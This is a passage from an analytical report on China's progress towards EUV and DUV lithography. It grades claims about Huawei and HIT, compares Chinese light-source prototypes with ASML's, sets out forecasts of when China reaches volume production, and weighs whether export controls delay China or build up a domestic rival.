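Headlines emphasized different parts of Yu's answer. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) led with Huawei confirming that China was developing EUV machines, while ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) led with Huawei admitting that China did not have them. Yu's answer supports both, but he spoke of China, not of a Huawei machine. He gave no timetable and did not mention HIT or the type of light source.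 He presented LogicFolding, Huawei's method of shortening the wiring inside a chip, as a way to improve chips while access to some technology remains restricted. Two days later Huawei launched its Mate 90 phones, whose top models use LogicFolding.

### How strong is each link?

In the table below, a claim is documented if a named person or institution has put it on record. "Unnamed sources" means a news organisation says it spoke to people with knowledge of the matter. A claim is unsupported if nobody has said how they know it.

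| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| HIT has built a 13.5 nm discharge source | HIT's 2018 paper | Documented |
| China is developing EUV machines | Yu's public answer | Documented |
| A prototype in Shenzhen generates EUV light | Two people with knowledge of the project | Unnamed sources |
| Huawei coordinates the EUV project | Three people | Unnamed sources |
| The Changchun institute worked on the prototype's optics | One person | Unnamed sources |
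| Huawei tested an LDP machine in Dongguan | X posts | Unsupported |
| HIT supplied the light source for a Huawei machine | Unidentified Chinese media | Unsupported |
| Trial production would start in the third quarter of 2025 | X posts | Unsupported, and contradicted by later reporting |

HIT could still have a smaller role in the Chinese EUV programme. Developers need EUV light for inspection and testing long before they have a complete machine, and HIT designed its 2018 source for such work. This would fit HIT's published work better than supplying the main light source, but nobody has reported a testing role either.

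## Does the work weaken export controls on EUV machines and AI chips?

HIT's published work barely changes the strength of the controls that keep China from buying EUV machines and the most powerful AI chips. China could get around both sets of controls by making such chips at home in large numbers, but it lacks much else besides a light source. Its progress with older DUV machines is a more immediate test of the controls than anything HIT has shown.

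### From a light source to an AI chip

The light source is one of three core parts of an EUV machine. Chinese brokers estimate that it makes up 15–20% of the machine's value, the optics 24–33% and the stages 12–15%, according to Wang Dong's *厚度决定速度* (2026) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost. The stages carry the wafer and must return it to the same position, within a few nanometres, for every layer. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss and its drive lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, under exclusive agreements.

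A chipmaker with a complete machine also needs masks and resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. An EUV mask is a mirror with the pattern on top, so a flaw buried in its reflective coating can print onto every chip. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market even for DUV resists and have barely begun research on EUV ones, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A Chinese EUV machine that depended on Japanese resist would still be vulnerable to export controls. The factory also needs advanced tools to deposit, etch and measure each layer, and the controls already restrict many of them.

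Even a powerful source can fail as a product. Japan's Gigaphoton reached 330 W and found no buyer. Continuous running is also demanding, and HIT's published debris test lasted only 1,500 pulses. Gigaphoton's *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) reported that the collector mirror lost less than 0.15% of its reflectivity per billion pulses at about 125 W. At ASML's 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take under six hours, so the mirror could lose up to 18% of its reflectivity in a month.

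HIT's source could be useful sooner for inspecting masks. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* calls the discharge method cost-effective for that job. The controls also cover inspection equipment, so HIT's work might weaken that smaller restriction years before it affected the ban on EUV machines.

### What China can make without EUV

China's advanced chips all come from ASML's DUV machines, which the country bought in large numbers before the rules tightened. Chipmakers make the finest layers by multi-patterning. In one version, self-aligned quadruple patterning, the machine prints a set of lines and the factory coats their sides with a thin film. Removing the original lines leaves two thin ones in place of each, and repeating the process leaves four. In principle, that lowers the DUV limit from about 36 nm to 9 nm, slightly finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure.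 But it produces only parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into circuits, and each must be aligned precisely.

Small misalignments ruin chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been working on a "5 nm" process this way (the name refers to a generation of chips, not the size of any feature). TrendForce, relaying investor data from another site, reported that SMIC's wafers could cost up to 50% more than those of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, with as few as 33% of the chips working. If 80% of TSMC's chips worked, each working SMIC chip would cost up to about 3.6 times as much. The SMIC figures are third-hand and describe a process still in development, so they illustrate how this method raises costs but don't reliably show by how much.

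Defects affect large chips most. If defects land at random, averaging one for every ten square centimetres of wafer, about 90% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would have none, compared with only 45% of AI chips measuring eight. Designers can make some of the damaged chips usable by switching off faulty sections.

A layer that needs three exposures takes roughly three times as long on the lithography machine, so the same number of machines finishes fewer wafers. According to Low and colleagues, more DUV machines would therefore let China make more AI chips at its current 7 nm level, while EUV machines would let it make better ones in volume. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association says in Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade* that EUV is "effectively indispensable" below 7 nm.

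### Two laser sources in Shanghai

Two other Chinese projects use laser-produced plasma, as ASML does, and both look closer to lithography than HIT's published source. Lin Nan's team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics uses a solid-state laser, which makes its light in a crystal or glass instead of carbon dioxide gas. The team has reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42%, below the 5.5% that commercial use requires, but thinks the method could approach 6%, according to *China Achieves Breakthrough in EUV Light Source Technology* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

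The lower figure need not be a serious handicap. The solid-state laser would make up the whole difference if it were 1.6 times as efficient as ASML's at turning electricity into laser light. Output power is the harder problem, since an efficient laboratory experiment can still produce very little light. The researchers suggested mask inspection and early exposure tests as the first uses.

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, has gone further towards a product. In October 2026 it showed a prototype source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. Its product page lists a 1,000 W drive laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display. Exhibition staff told the newspaper Jiefang Daily that 90% of the parts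 were domestic and that mass production of the source was three to five years away.

The product page does not specify where Langdao measured the 15 W, but it was probably at the plasma, unless the source's conversion efficiency is well above 2%. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) puts the efficiency above 2%. At 2%, a 1,000 W laser makes 20 W of EUV light at the plasma. Getting 15 W to intermediate focus would require keeping 75% of that light, but a mirror with 70% reflectivity could not deliver that much even if it caught all of it. HIT's 2018 prototype produced 1.4 W at the plasma.

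Langdao may have about ten times HIT's published output, but it is far behind the 250 W that ASML had at intermediate focus in 2018. Its drive laser would also need much more power, since ASML's delivers 40 to 50 kW. Langdao's achievement is in assembling the system. According to Wang Dong, its prototype is the first Chinese one to run the laser, tin droplets, collector, vacuum system and controls together. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces the company to a gas-discharge plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. If discharge specialists chose a laser for their own product, that is slight evidence against using HIT's method for lithography.

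Jo (2026) interviewed two South Korean specialists for the Korea Herald article *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and both were sceptical of Langdao's announcement. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, said he did not know where Langdao had measured its output and that key details were unverified. He compared the announcement to one that Esol, a South Korean maker of EUV sources for inspection, could make. He said Esol could truthfully claim to have built a source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

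Ahn thinks China may publicise prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless and should be lifted. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed to pressure within China, where state-backed projects must show results and publicity helps them raise money. Kim's explanation fits the HIT prize better, because the contest rewarded research with commercial promise. We can't tell from either motive whether the specifications are true.

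### A forecast from ASML's history

Ahn has also said that China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but is unlikely to have one for high-volume production within a decade. Low and colleagues reach a similar view by a more explicit method. They count how long ASML and its customers took to get from an early milestone to large-scale chip production, then add that time to the date when China reached a comparable milestone. The endpoint is large-scale production of 7 nm chips for immersion DUV and 5 nm chips for EUV, so a machine that prints a few working chips does not count.

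| Machine | Path outside China | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to the same production | 27 | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV | ASML's 2007 machines to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
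| DUV | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production | 11 | Prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV | Industry consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV | The same path | 23 | Huawei's wider chip effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to the same production | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

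They use these dates to estimate that China will reach commercial-scale DUV in the mid-2030s and EUV in the late 2030s. They present these estimates as starting points to adjust. The main weakness is that the estimates are based on a single company and depend heavily on the chosen start date. Moving the start of China's EUV effort from 2015 to 2021 delays the EUV estimate by six years.

Several things could make China faster. It knows which methods worked, and it can recruit former ASML engineers, steal designs and take apart the machines it owns. The state's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its third phase, with lithography among its targets. Better AI could help with simulation and software, though experiments would still take time. The AI Futures Project forecast gives ASML's early work with xenon as an example of a dead end that China can skip. HIT still spent about a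 decade on xenon, which was a sensible choice for inspection.

Other factors suggest later dates. ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also invested in it. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and have avoided domestic lithography machines. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". China's suppliers are also weaker, and one missing part or material can delay the whole machine.

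Some forecasters are more optimistic about China. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Low and colleagues point out that ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's date is compatible with their forecast. Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University expects a "Chinese ASML" within a decade, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026), though the headline gives a much earlier date.

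### The first Chinese immersion machines

The first evidence on the DUV half of the forecast came within six weeks. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five due that year and 20 in 2027. The first would go to SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers, according to *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026). Reuters then identified the manufacturer as Aishengna, which, according to James, had absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

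ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news as an embarrassment for the forecast. The headline misstates the forecast, whose DUV dates start in 2032 and refer to large-scale production of 7 nm chips, whereas the first machines are for validation on production lines. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the South China Morning Post that delivering a machine is different from qualifying it for commercial use, which means running it day and night for a year.

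The numbers are also small. ASML supplied 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to fnnews (2026), a South Korean news site. Even if Aishengna made 20 a year for three years, the total would be less than six months of ASML's output.

How much the news should change the forecast depends on how good the machines are. The Financial Times compared an earlier version with ASML's NXT:1950i, which Low and colleagues date to 2009, nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. By their method, matching it in 2026 would give a forecast of 2035, well within their range. But the new machine can reportedly reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. If it does so as well as the NXT:1980Di of 2015, the same calculation gives 2029. Aishengna has published neither the machine's speed nor its alignment accuracy, so 2035 is the safer estimate for now.

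The supply of foreign parts may limit production more than engineering does. James reports that many key components come from Japan and that late deliveries from there held the 2026 target to five machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the leading Chinese machine has Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says ASML is its only customer for lithography optics. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays that report, including its account of Huawei's role in funding suppliers and getting their machines into factories. If Zeiss is not supplying the lenses directly, each additional machine needs either another set from a third party or a Chinese replacement.

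Export controls are easier to evade for parts than for complete EUV machines. ASML denied in June 2026 that it had shipped any EUV machine, or component designed for one, to China. Liu (2026) notes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need long installation and regular service. Smuggling one would be very hard, but lenses and other parts can pass through intermediaries.

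### Do the controls buy time or build a rival?

The case for the controls is that they delay China during years that could matter a great deal. CSIS says the United States aims to keep China behind in computing capacity, and it considers EUV still firmly out of China's reach. Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, which loses sales because of the restrictions, has estimated that they delay China's chip technology by 10 to 15 years.

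The value of such a delay depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives before the late 2030s, Low and colleagues' dates imply that China will still lack commercial-scale EUV. If it arrives in the 2040s, the controls may have achieved little. Their forecast also includes the possibility that powerful AI could speed up Chinese work on lithography, which complicates this argument. The need to build factories and run physical tests would limit the speedup, but China would not be limited to the pace at which ASML developed EUV.

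Critics reply that the controls give China's equipment makers customers and money they would not otherwise have. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), a reprint of a Korea Herald article, says the controls are pushing China to speed up its own EUV development. The experts it quotes, however, doubt that mass production will follow this decade. China's Foreign Ministry also objects that the restrictions violate trade rules and disrupt supply chains.

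There is good evidence that export controls make Chinese chip factories more willing to buy domestic equipment. Domestic equipment rose from about 10% of their purchases to 35% in three years, James reports, and since the end of 2025 factories adding capacity must buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. The effect is weakest in lithography, where the domestic share is 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging. The controls did not create the lithography projects at SMEE and HIT, which both started more than a decade before the Dutch government let ASML's licence lapse.

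The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would sharpen the trade-off. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, and the servicing of machines they already own. The servicing ban would directly reduce China's current output of AI chips, a far larger effect than any HIT's source is likely to have soon. But it would also mean that ASML was no longer the safer choice for Chinese factories, which would give Aishengna the customers that SMEE never had.
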